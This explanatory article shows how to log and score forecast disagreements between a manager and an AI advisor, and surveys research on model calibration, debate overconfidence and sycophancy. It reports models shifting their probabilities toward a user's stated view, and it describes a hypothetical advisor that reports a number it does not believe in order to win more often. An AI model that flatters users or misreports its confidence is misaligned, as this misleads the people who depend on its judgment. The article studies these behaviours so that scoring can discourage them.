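Counting how often the advisor's number was closer to the outcome than the user's would be simpler, but it can favor the user even when the advisor has the right probability. Suppose the advisor gives a 40% chance that a supplier will miss a delivery, the user gives 10%, and the true chance is 40%. The delivery arrives in six cases out of ten, and in those cases the user's 10% is closer, so the advisor loses most of these disagreements.

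| | Cases in ten | Score difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier misses the delivery | 4 | +0.45 | +1.80 |
| Delivery arrives | 6 | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| All | 10 | +0.09 on average | +0.90 |

Rounding both forecasts to a yes or a no would be no better, because both would become "the delivery will arrive" and the log would contain no disagreement.

A win count does not measure the size of the errors, as data from *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) show. Online workers estimated how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their release before trial. Among workers who received no advice, the worker's estimate was at least as close to the outcome as a risk algorithm's in 52% of cases. That figure includes ties, so it does not show who was closer more often. The workers' average Brier score was 0.281, much worse than the algorithm's 0.195.

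Win counting also gives the advisor no reason to report the p it believes. If the user says 10%, then answers of 11%, 40% and 100% all win if the event happens and lose if it doesn't. Only the side of the user's number matters, and the advisor can win more often by choosing the side it doesn't believe. An advisor that believed 40% and wanted as many wins as possible would report 9%, because the delivery will probably arrive. It would win six times in ten, but it would be telling the user that her supplier was slightly safer than she thought when it believed the supplier was riskier.

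The score difference removes this incentive. In the same situation, the advisor's expected score difference is +0.09 if it reports 40%, −0.006 if it reports 9%, and −0.27 if it reports 100%.

### Why silence should score zero

An advisor with nothing to add can stay silent. The user then stays at q, just as she would if the advisor had said q. Setting p = q in the formula gives a score difference of zero whatever the outcome, so silence should also score zero.

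*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a forecasting market built on the same principle. Each participant may replace the current forecast and earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Repeating the current forecast therefore earns nothing, but participants who disagree with it expect to profit from reporting their own.

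Under the Brier difference, an advisor that believes p when the user believes q expects to gain (p − q)² by reporting p, which is positive whenever p and q differ. It can't raise this expected gain by exaggerating, because it has no control over q, and the rest of the score difference is its own Brier score, which is proper. The advisor may still lose on any one claim, and a language model may not try to maximize its score. But a user who selects or trains advisors on total score difference would not favour those that withhold their doubts.

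A record of plain Brier scores would favour advisors that stay quiet about uncertain questions, which are often the ones on which users need help. Suppose an advisor has an average score of 0.10, and its evidence about the release supports a probability of 50%. Giving that forecast would score 0.25 and make its average worse, so it would have a better average if it said nothing.

If the score differences are averaged only over the cases in which the advisor spoke, a useful correction can lower the average. An advisor with an average of +0.09, for example, would lower it by adding a correction worth +0.01. Adding up the differences, or averaging them over every claim in the log with silence counted as zero, avoids this. Metaculus ranks tournament participants by a weighted sum of differences in log scores, with zero for any question they skip. Even a sum relies on the advisor gaining in proportion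 to its score, which a contest with one big prize does not ensure. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) warns that such contests can encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe.

A busy manager may not want to hear about gaps smaller than 0.10. If the log scores those gaps as zero, an advisor that believes 72% when she says 80% scores zero if it reports 72%, but has an expected score of +0.006 if it reports 70%. It is safer to collect and score the advisor's probability p for every claim, and use the 0.10 threshold only to decide which disagreements to show her. This also reveals cases where the advisor agreed with her and both were wrong. In a log that allows silence, those cases look the same as cases where the advisor had no opinion.

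### What an entry needs

The first entry in the log has a claim, two probabilities and a source, but it needs a few more details before it can be used as evidence about the advisor.

| Field | Release example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.0 is on the public download page |
| Resolution date and rule | Midnight on 30 June. A beta version does not count. A cancelled release counts as not shipped |
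| q, before the user sees the advice | 0.80, at 09:10 on 1 May |
| p, before the advisor sees q | 0.50, at 09:20 on 1 May |
| Stakes | Announcing a date that slips costs $60,000. Announcing one that holds earns $30,000 |
| Model version | Exact model name, instructions, tools and documents |
| User's final probability and decision | 0.65, no announcement |

**Resolution.** The resolution rule has to cover awkward cases, such as a cancelled release, before they happen. If cancellation voided the entry, the log would leave out the projects that went worst, and an advisor that had warned about them would get no credit. The user should also wait until the resolution date to add an entry to the total, even if the outcome is clear earlier. If a release is due by the end of June, it can ship in May, but nobody can be sure it has missed the deadline until June ends. A total taken in early June would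 therefore include early successes but no failures, which would favour whoever was more optimistic. Metaculus corrects for a similar bias in questions that can resolve early.

The manager and the advisor give their probabilities independently. The manager writes down hers, q, first, because after reading the advice she can't be sure what she would have said without it. The advisor then gives its probability, p, in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention q, because models tend to shift towards the user's view. Any documents the advisor receives also need checking, since a project plan containing "management is 80% confident" would reveal q.

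Nechepurenko and Shuvalov enforce this order with cryptography. Each agent first submits a digital fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals the forecasts only after the deadline, so no agent can copy another or change its answer. A manager can get most of the benefit from a form that hides each number until both are submitted.

Noti and Chen split their advisor into two programs. The first estimated the risk without using the person's prediction. The second used both the estimate and the prediction to decide whether to show the estimate. They separated the programs so that training would reward the first only for accuracy, not for pushing people in a particular direction.

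Even when p is hidden, q can become less independent over time. Some of Noti and Chen's participants saw the algorithm's estimate after every prediction, and their initial predictions for later defendants came to resemble its estimates. They almost stopped answering 0%, an answer the algorithm never gave. People who received no advice gave that answer 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The gaps in a long log may therefore shrink partly because the user has learned to imitate her advisor.

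With these costs, announcing the date is worthwhile only if the release has more than a 67% chance of shipping. The manager's 80% is above that threshold and the advisor's 50% is below it, so this disagreement matters more than an equally large one between 70% and 100%. Following the advisor saves $60,000 if the release slips and gives up $30,000 if it ships. These amounts show what the decision was worth but not how accurate p was, because 50% and 5% lead to the same decision. The log therefore needs to include both the stakes and the score difference.

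If the user wants important disagreements to count for more, she can multiply each score difference by a weight. She has to set the weight when she enters the disagreement, because otherwise she could decide after losing that the question was unimportant.

The record of a disagreement needs the model version as well as the product name, because the model and its instructions can change while the name stays the same. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan to give all the models in their benchmark the same instructions, tools and schedule, so that differences in score come from the models. A manager can't hold everything constant for years, but she can record each change and check whether the scores changed with it.

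The final probability lets the user divide the score difference into two parts, as Hanson's market divides the reward between successive participants. The manager moved from 80% to 65%. If the release slips, her Brier score improves by 0.22 because she moved toward the advisor's number, and it would have improved by another 0.17 if she had adopted that number completely. The two parts add up to the score difference of +0.39.

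### Turning an objection into a forecast

Advisors don't always state their objections as probabilities. Suppose the manager plans to cut testing from six weeks to two, and the advisor replies that the plan is bad. She can't score that reply, so she asks what she would see if the advisor were right. It answers that customers would find serious faults that a longer test would have caught.

She turns this into a claim: "If we test for two weeks, customers will report at least ten critical bugs within 30 days of release." The claim is checked against the company's bug tracker, using the existing definition of "critical". The advisor gives the claim a 60% probability, and she gives it 20%.

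The threshold of ten has to be chosen carefully. Both parties might give 95% to at least one critical bug and 2% to at least a hundred, and she couldn't use either claim to learn who understands the product better. A good threshold matters to the decision and puts p and q far apart. If no such threshold exists, the two may not disagree about bugs at all.

"Bad" also implies a comparison. A 60% risk of ten critical bugs may be acceptable if six weeks of testing would only lower it to 55%. So the manager asks for a second probability, assuming she keeps the longer test. The advisor gives 25% and she gives 15%. The advisor therefore thinks the shorter test adds 35 percentage points of risk, while she thinks it adds five. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls such numbers decision-contingent estimates. His examples include a company's share price if it dismisses its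 chief executive and a patient's lifespan if she chooses a particular treatment. Only the claim about the option the manager chooses will resolve, because nobody observes the outcome of the other.

One objection can produce several claims. The advisor might also predict more refunds and a delay to version 4.1. If the software is full of bugs, all three predictions will probably come true, and the advisor will get credit three times for one insight. Metaculus typically reduces the weight of tournament questions that are highly correlated. The manager could do the same by giving each of the three claims a weight of one third.

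It may eventually be possible to score the written objection directly. Wu describes ElicitationGPT, a system that uses a language model to summarise text and answer questions about it, then applies proper scoring rules to the result. Wu tested it on peer grading and found that simply asking a language model to grade the text was open to manipulation. A manager with one objection and a bug tracker can check a claim with a date attached more easily than they can score the text.

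### Objections about values

Some disagreements remain even when the advisor and the user agree on every probability. Hanson's paper on market scoring rules notes that people's choices depend on both their probabilities and how much they value each outcome (their utilities). A recommendation alone therefore doesn't show which of the two led to it.

Suppose the manager and the advisor both give the release a 75% chance of shipping on time. She wants to announce the date because 75% is above her threshold of 67%. The advisor recommends against it because it considers a broken promise to customers as bad as a loss of $150,000, which would raise the threshold to 83%. Their probabilities are equal (p = q), so the score difference will be zero whether or not the release ships on time.

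Part of this dispute may still be factual. If the advisor expects a missed date to cost more in refunds and cancelled contracts than the manager does, they can each forecast those amounts. But if they agree on the money too, and the advisor just cares more than the manager does that customers can rely on what the company tells them, no download page or bug tracker can settle the disagreement. The manager could survey customers to find out how many would feel misled, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give their feelings.

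A good record on release dates is weak evidence that the advisor judges well what the company owes its customers. The manager should list objections about those obligations separately, with the reasons for them. If she enters them in the log as zeros, they will look like cases in which the advisor had nothing to say.

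## Can a model's stated confidence in its disagreement be trusted?

The scores in the log are only as reliable as p, the advisor's probability. In the release example, the manager asked for a number and got 50%. A language model produces "50%" the same way it produces the rest of its text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and this process doesn't guarantee that half of the releases it rates at 50% will ship. The number may also depend on how the manager phrased the question, whether she mentioned her own view, and how long the conversation had run.

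### Three ways to get a probability

Asking for a number is the simplest method, and it works with every model. Researchers call the result stated or verbalised confidence.

Software can also read the probabilities from which the model picks its words. Before writing a token, the model gives every candidate a raw score. If the manager restricts the answer to "yes" or "no", the two raw scores give a probability:

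probability of "yes" = e^(yes/T) / (e^(yes/T) + e^(no/T))

The temperature, T, controls how extreme the result is. If "yes" scores 4 points higher than "no", the formula gives 98% at T = 1. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B needed T = 3.3 for its confidence to roughly match its accuracy on questions about the latitudes of cities. At that setting, the same 4 points give 77%. Finding the right T takes many questions with known answers, which a manager with a short log doesn't have. Users also can't see some models' raw scores.

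The manager could instead ask the same question twenty times in fresh conversations and count the answers. This measures the model's consistency, which is useful when a question has a definite answer that the model may or may not know. It works poorly for forecasts, because an advisor that always names the likelier outcome would answer "it will ship" all twenty times for a release it gives a 60% chance of shipping. She would do better to ask for a probability each time and average the results.

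### How well calibrated are they?

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is always 20 percentage points too confident has an error of 0.20.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured stated confidence and token probabilities in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness. The questions came from HotpotQA, a reading test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The calibration error was 0.37 for stated confidence and 0.36 for token probabilities, so both were far too high.

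The token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher token probability about 72% of the time. For stated confidence the figure was 50%, no better than chance. The token probabilities were too high because the model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so by the time it writes the answer, hardly any other word is likely.

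Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, similarly reports that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer and whether it is correct, while stated confidence is closer to a measure of how ready the model is to commit to it. By contrast, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, according to Damani and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because stated confidence can match accuracy on average and still be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. The findings also come from different models, so anyone using a new model would have to test its stated confidence separately.

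Stated confidence also depends on the instructions. Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o and found that the models' confidence varied less with task difficulty than people's does. It also shifted in stereotyped ways when the prompt assigned a persona, such as an expert, a layman, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. These are old models, but keeping the persona constant is easy. If the manager's prompt begins "You are a senior release engineer", it should begin that way for every entry.

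Damani and colleagues had a model write several separate analyses of the same answer, each ending in a confidence. The confidences usually differed little, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly. Repeated sampling can also expose inconsistency. When the same model gave conflicting answers to a question in different samples, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100% on topics outside its training. The manager can check for this by asking in one conversation for the chance that version 4.0 ships on time and in another for the chance that it doesn't. If she gets 60% and 65%, at least one number is wrong because they add up to more than 100%.

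### Confidence in the middle of an argument

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) measured how a model's confidence changes when an opponent argues back. Ten models took part in 60 three-round debates on policy questions. After every round, each debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings in a debate should add up to 100, and the average across all debaters should be 50.

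The debaters initially put their chance of winning at 72.9% on average. After three rounds of reading the other side's arguments, that average had risen to 83%. In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%), both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning. Two opponents who both say 83% have an average Brier score of 0.36, whichever wins. If both had ignored the debate and said 50%, they would have scored better, at 0.25.

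A strong model facing a weak one might have good reason to start a debate more than 50% confident of winning, so the experiment included a control in which models debated copies of themselves. Their average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the instructions gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%, confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The models' private notes sometimes didn't match the confidence ratings they gave, so an advisor's written reasoning may not explain its stated confidence.

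The manager's dispute resembles these debates in that the two parties' claims can't both be right, and the model sees the opposing case before it gives a new confidence figure. But a debater has a side to defend from the start, and its success depends on a judge, who may reward the better argument even if its conclusion is false. A download page settles the question about the release. The debater's opponent was also another model, while an advisor argues with a user, and its answers tend to drift towards the user's views. The experiment therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the advisor's confidence would rise or fall in an argument with the manager. It suggests, though, that a confidence figure given after three rounds of argument can be worse than one given before.

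### Confidence after criticism

Kumaran and colleagues found movements in both directions and could partly separate the causes. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded its token probabilities. In a second prompt, they gave it the answer and accuracy of another model, both of which they had made up, and asked for a final choice. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the conditions and blanked it out in the rest.

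When the model saw neither its first answer nor any advice, its average confidence did not change. Showing it the first answer without advice left it overconfident by 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information.

Contradiction had the opposite effect. If the model is 80% confident and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence to 63%. With the first answer hidden, the model's average adjustment was 2.58 times as large as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37% and make it switch sides. When the advice agreed with the model, the adjustment was only 1.1 times the correct amount.

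The model even reacted to advice that the prompt described as 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. When this advice contradicted its answer, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also overreacted to contradiction, and they were less likely to change their initial answer when it was shown to them.

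When the model could see its first answer and also received opposing advice, the two biases partly cancelled, and it ended up overconfident by about 9 points. That cancellation was luck, and a different conversation could produce a different balance. If the manager tells her advisor that she disagrees and its estimate falls from 50% to 35%, she can't tell how much of the change reflects her evidence. The experiment also doesn't measure any tendency to please the user, because the criticism was attributed to a model rather than the user.

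### How far a user's opinion moves the number

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how much a user's stance influences the replies of 18 models. They wrote 349 claims and had other models generate 32 prompts about each, some credulous and some sceptical, without adding new evidence. Two judge models then estimated the probability implied by each prompt and by each reply. The Pander Score is the slope between the two, multiplied by 100.

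The slope uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of 1.39. A score of 20 means that the model's log-odds move a fifth as far as the user's. An advisor with that score might give a probability of 50% when the user has no apparent view. If the manager shows that she believes 80%, the advisor's log-odds should rise by 0.28, which raises its probability to 57%.

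The scores depend on whether the user discusses a claim or assigns a task that presupposes it. The table applies the published scores to the manager's release.

| Model | Score in conversation | 50% becomes | Score on tasks | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | 50% | +19 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | 52% | +18 | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | 55% | +34 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | 56% | +65 | 71% |
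| GLM-5.2 | +28 | 60% | +70 | 73% |

All 18 models scored higher on tasks. The paper's example is a doctor who writes that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report in favour of discharge. The manager's equivalent is "Draft the announcement for 30 June". With GLM-5.2, the disagreement would shrink from 30 points to about 7, below the 10-point threshold she might use for alerts. If 50% was the correct probability, the advisor's expected score difference would fall from 0.09 to 0.04.

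These conversions are rough. The scores are averages over claims that are mostly unlike release dates, and they measure the confidence that judges infer from ordinary prose, which may differ from a number the manager asks for directly. They also depend on which judge model is used. One of the two, used alone, gave task scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other. The ranking of models is much more stable than the scores. A low score isn't always good, since a model that never changed its position would get zero.

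Models' answers also depend on how certain the user sounds. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) added phrases to questions, ranging from "I think maybe" to statements of certainty, and forced six models to reply with one word. In general, the more certain the user sounded, the more the answers shifted towards the user's view. Adding "Do not be sycophantic" to the prompt was unreliable and made some models worse. A longer prompt worked better. It gave the model ten examples of working out what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. On contested yes/no questions, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain. (The scale is logarithmic, and a score of 1 means the model gives an answer ten times as often when the user leans towards it as when the user leans away.) But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users on these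 questions, contradicted them even more.

Those questions have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether the longer prompt makes a model more accurate. Hiding q avoids the problem for most entries in a log. The prompt may be worth trying when the user's opinion appears throughout the documents and she can't remove it.

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence shifts during a conversation even if the user never disagrees. Three models were asked neutral follow-up questions such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Over five turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average confidence fell by 3.2 points, mostly on open-ended questions. The changes for GPT-5.2 (+0.7 points) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (+0.1) were not statistically significant.

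This evidence is weak because each model answered only 15 questions in the multi-turn condition, and the paper's abstract and results give different statistics for Gemini. The paper also reports that calibration error fell steeply when the models answered the same question again in a fresh conversation, where they should have no memory of the earlier attempt, so something other than learning must explain the fall. The direction of any drift remains unclear, but using a fresh conversation for each forecast avoids the problem.

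### Does training a model to agree ruin its calibration?

A user might worry that training on human approval has made even a model's blind p unreliable. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to cause this damage on purpose by training Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus a bonus for sounding certain. Sahoo then used 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions to compare the result with the original model and a version trained on ordinary trivia.

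The calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary training and 0.103 after sycophantic training. The error after sycophantic training was not statistically significantly higher than the original model's (p = 0.38) or the error after ordinary training (p = 0.41), so the paper did not find the collapse its title refers to.

It also did not show that sycophantic training is harmless. The training was short, and from the start the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts. The exam questions also contained no user opinion, and a model could stay calibrated on neutral questions but defer as soon as a user states a view. That would justify hiding q but not distrusting a blind p.

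Sahoo also corrected all three models' probabilities with a formula fitted to 200 questions. The sycophantic model's error fell from 0.107 to 0.042 on the remaining 800. Sahoo stresses that this is higher than the ordinary version's 0.037, but it is lower than the original model's 0.060. If miscalibration is systematic, a user can remove much of it afterwards.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

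Damani and colleagues tried to fix the problem in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and a confidence c, and subtracts a Brier score:

reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

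Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that reports 70% confidence earns an average reward of 0.49, and one that reports 100% earns 0.40. In general, a model that honestly reports its answer's probability s of being right earns s² on average. Because s² rises with s, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the point for correctness and the Brier score. Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the log score would leave this problem even with the point for correctness. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated at 30% confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence would earn 0. The Brier score works with the point for correctness because its penalty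 has a limit.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that uncertainty was often justified. Then they tested the model on HotpotQA and on six question sets it hadn't trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
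|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score helped much less, reducing its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

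The gain shrinks on unfamiliar topics. An error of 0.21 is half that of ordinary training, but confidence and accuracy still differ by about 21 percentage points on average. A manager's release dates are likely to be unfamiliar in this sense. RLCR's results also come from one small model, and its test questions had answers that were already known, whereas nobody knows in May whether a release will ship in June.

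Later work builds on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while still reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) starts from RLCR and trains models to reason about a distribution of possible answers.

None of the eight question sets in the RLCR experiments includes a user who disagrees. The improvement is an average over all questions, and as with the 100 releases, an average can hide large errors in the disagreements. Botas and colleagues describe two tests that do put pressure on the model. BASIL compares changes in a model's stated probabilities with a Bayesian standard, and PARROT measures how claims of authority affect a model's accuracy and token probabilities. Both tests measure sycophancy, and they don't show whether a better-calibrated model is also better calibrated when it contradicts someone.

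A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take forecasting questions that have already resolved, but too recently for the models to know the answers, along with the probabilities people gave at the time. They would get probabilities from an ordinary model and an RLCR model without showing either one the person's probability, keep the questions on which model and person differed by more than 30 points, and compare the two models' calibration on those. Repeating the test with the person's probability shown would measure how much of any advantage for the RLCR model remains.

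### Which number should go in the log?

A stated number is the best choice for most users, because any model can give one and it can express a probability the model reached by reasoning. Token probabilities may be better at picking out errors. If they are available, the manager can ask for a one-word answer in a separate conversation and store its token probability beside p. After enough entries have resolved, she can compare the two Brier scores and keep the better method. She should decide which number is the official p before she compares them, or she will be tempted to score whichever one did better.

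The evidence is stronger on when to ask for the model's confidence. In the debates and the latitude experiment, confidence changed without good reason once an argument had begun or the model had seen its own earlier answer. The fresh conversation that produces p should therefore leave out q, any earlier answer from the advisor, and any task that assumes the release will ship. Asking five times with the same prompt and averaging the answers reduces the noise a little, but it won't correct an error that all five share.

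The manager will still want to argue with her advisor, and she may know something that should change its forecast. She can log the advisor's revised number after the argument in a separate field and score it too. If the revised numbers score better than the original ones over time, her objections are adding useful information. If they score worse, she is talking the advisor out of good forecasts.

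Once she has enough outcomes, she can recalibrate p, as Sahoo did with 200 questions. She could do this separately for a few bands of confidence, as people who check labelled data do, but a product manager may log only a dozen releases a year, which is probably too few to split up.

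## How large a record does it take, and how much weight does it justify?

Suppose the manager and her advisor have disagreed about ten releases. The advisor said 50% each time, she said 80% each time, and five of the ten were late. If the advisor's 50% was right every time, that exact sequence of results had a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If her 80% was right, the probability was 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 9,500. The results were therefore about 9.3 times as likely on the advisor's view as on hers.

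The log already contains this ratio. Each late release adds 0.92 to the sum of log score differences and each punctual one subtracts 0.47, so the ten entries add up to +2.23, and e^2.23 is 9.3. The rule works for any mixture of gaps:

odds for the advisor afterwards = odds beforehand × e^(sum of log score differences)

If the manager began with even odds, the advisor's share of the probability is now 9.3/10.3, or 90%. She should use that share as the weight on the advisor's number, so her forecast for the next such release should be 90% of the advisor's number plus 10% of her own.

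| Late releases out of ten | Odds for the advisor | Weight | Forecast for the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 to 1 | 0.13 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.58 to 1 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 4 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 | 59% |
| 5 | 9.3 to 1 | 0.90 | 53% |

Each additional late release multiplies the odds by four, so a single delay can change which of them she should mostly believe. The result also depends on her starting odds. If she had begun at 4 to 1 against the advisor, five late releases would bring the odds to 2.3 to 1 in its favour and the weight to 0.70.

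### When neither of them is right

The calculation assumes that one of the two is right, meaning that such releases ship either 50% or 80% of the time. If the true figure is 66%, the two have about the same expected log score, and a sensible weight is about one half. But after 100 releases, the odds would typically be around 700 to 1 in favor of one party or the other, depending on chance.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this effect because software for reconstructing evolutionary trees kept reporting near-certainty for trees that contradicted one another. Their simplest case is a fair coin and two theories, one giving heads a 40% chance and the other 60%. The theories are equally wrong, but after 1,000 tosses about 73% of data sets give one of them a probability above 99%. If the two chances are instead 42% and 60%, the first theory is closer to the truth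 and is favored eventually, but after 1,000 tosses about 15% of data sets still give the worse theory a probability above 99%. The problem disappears when both theories err in the same direction, so it affects only disagreements in which the truth lies between p and q.

The sum of log score differences is still a fair comparison of past scores, but it does not give the odds that the advisor is right. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) uses the same log ratio to compare two forecasting systems without assuming that either is true.

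A simple fix is to include weights between 0 and 1. The manager could start with five candidate weights (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), treat them as equally likely, and update all five on the same ten releases. If five releases are late, the average weight is 0.70 instead of 0.90, and if two are late, it is 0.31 instead of 0.13. If the truth is about halfway between the two forecasts, the average weight will now settle on 0.5 as the record grows.

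### How many disagreements does it take?

The Brier differences for the same ten releases support a much more cautious conclusion than odds of 9.3 to 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to comparing language models statistically, recommends computing the uncertainty from the question-by-question differences, because chance affects two forecasters' scores in similar ways when they find the same questions hard. The differences average +0.09, and their standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number, is about 0.10. The 95% interval for the advisor's true advantage runs from roughly −0.11 to +0.29, so the manager can't rule out that her own forecasts are better.

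To plan a record, she can ask for 80% power at the 5% level. A test like that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detects a real difference of the assumed size 80% of the time. For this, the expected average has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 as a margin for bad luck). When the advisor's p is the true probability, the expected difference is the gap squared and its standard deviation is twice the gap times √(p(1 − p)), so the number of disagreements needed is

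n = (2.8 × standard deviation / expected difference)²
≈ 31.4 × p(1 − p) / gap²

| Advisor (correct) | User | Gap | Expected difference | Standard deviation | Disagreements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 27 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 88 |
| 65% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.14 | about 320 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | about 750 |

For a given p, halving the gap quadruples the number needed. At a dozen releases a year, the manager would need more than seven years to reach the number in the second row, even if every release produced a 30-point disagreement.

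These figures also favor the advisor because they assume its forecast is exactly right. Forecasts of 50% and 80% score equally well on average if the true rate is their midpoint, 65%, so the test is whether such releases ship less than 65% of the time. If the true rate is 60%, the advisor's forecast is still closer, but showing this takes about 750 disagreements.

Rejecting the manager's own number is far quicker. If these releases really ship 50% of the time, she has to tell 50% from 80%, twice the distance, and about 17 disagreements are enough:

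n = ((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.3)² ≈ 17

But that result wouldn't show that the advisor is the better forecaster. If the true figure were 70%, a long enough record would let us reject her 80%, even though her estimate would still be closer than the advisor's.

When two good forecasters mostly agree, it can take a large record to find out which is better. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds over ten years of Major League Baseball games. After 25,165 games, the Vegas odds had the better average Brier score by somewhere between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The difference became clear only after about 10,000 games.

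### Three ways to set the weight

Suppose the manager's company has several products, and she now has forty resolved disagreements:

| Disagreements | Advisor, p | Manager, q | Shipped on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 80% | 13 (65%) |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 7 (70%) |
| 10 | 85% | 60% | 8 (80%) |

A **recalibration table** uses the last column directly. When the advisor next says 50% against her 80%, she forecasts 65%, the share of such releases that have shipped. A real log would group p and q into bands. The method makes no assumption about how the two forecasts combine, and it would have worked in the 80%-against-40% cases, where averaging fails. Its weakness is that each band has few entries. With ten entries, a frequency of 70% has a standard error of about 14 points. She can reduce this noise by adding imaginary cases that follow her own forecast. Ten imaginary releases at 80% would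 turn the first row's 13 out of 20 into 21 out of 30, or 70%.

**Regression** uses all forty disagreements to estimate one weight. It looks for the w that would have given the blend q + w(p − q) the best total Brier score, and the answer has a simple form:

w = sum of (p − q)(y − q) / sum of (p − q)²

The 50%-against-80% row adds 20 × (−0.30) × (0.65 − 0.80) = 0.90 to the top and 20 × 0.30² = 1.80 to the bottom. One of the other two rows adds 1.00 to the top and 2.50 to the bottom, and the other adds 0.50 and 0.625. The weight is therefore 2.40/4.925, or about 0.49. The forecast for the next 50%-against-80% release is again 65%.

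The standard error of this weight is about 0.21, so the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.89. Forty disagreements, which take most managers several years to accumulate, are enough to show that the advisor deserves some weight, but they give little indication of how much. The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar regression to an AI system's forecasts and prediction market prices, and the interval for the AI's weight still ran from 0.12 to 0.47 with 1,610 questions.

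The advisor actually scored slightly worse than the manager over these forty disagreements, with a total score difference of −0.125. It deserves a weight of almost one half anyway. The algebra explains why:

total score difference = (2w − 1) × sum of (p − q)²

The total is positive only if w is above one half, so an advisor can lose to its user on average and still have information that she lacks. Blending at 0.49 would have improved the manager's Brier score by about 0.03 per disagreement, though this figure is slightly high because the weight was fitted to the same data. A manager who switched off every advisor with a negative total would lose that improvement.

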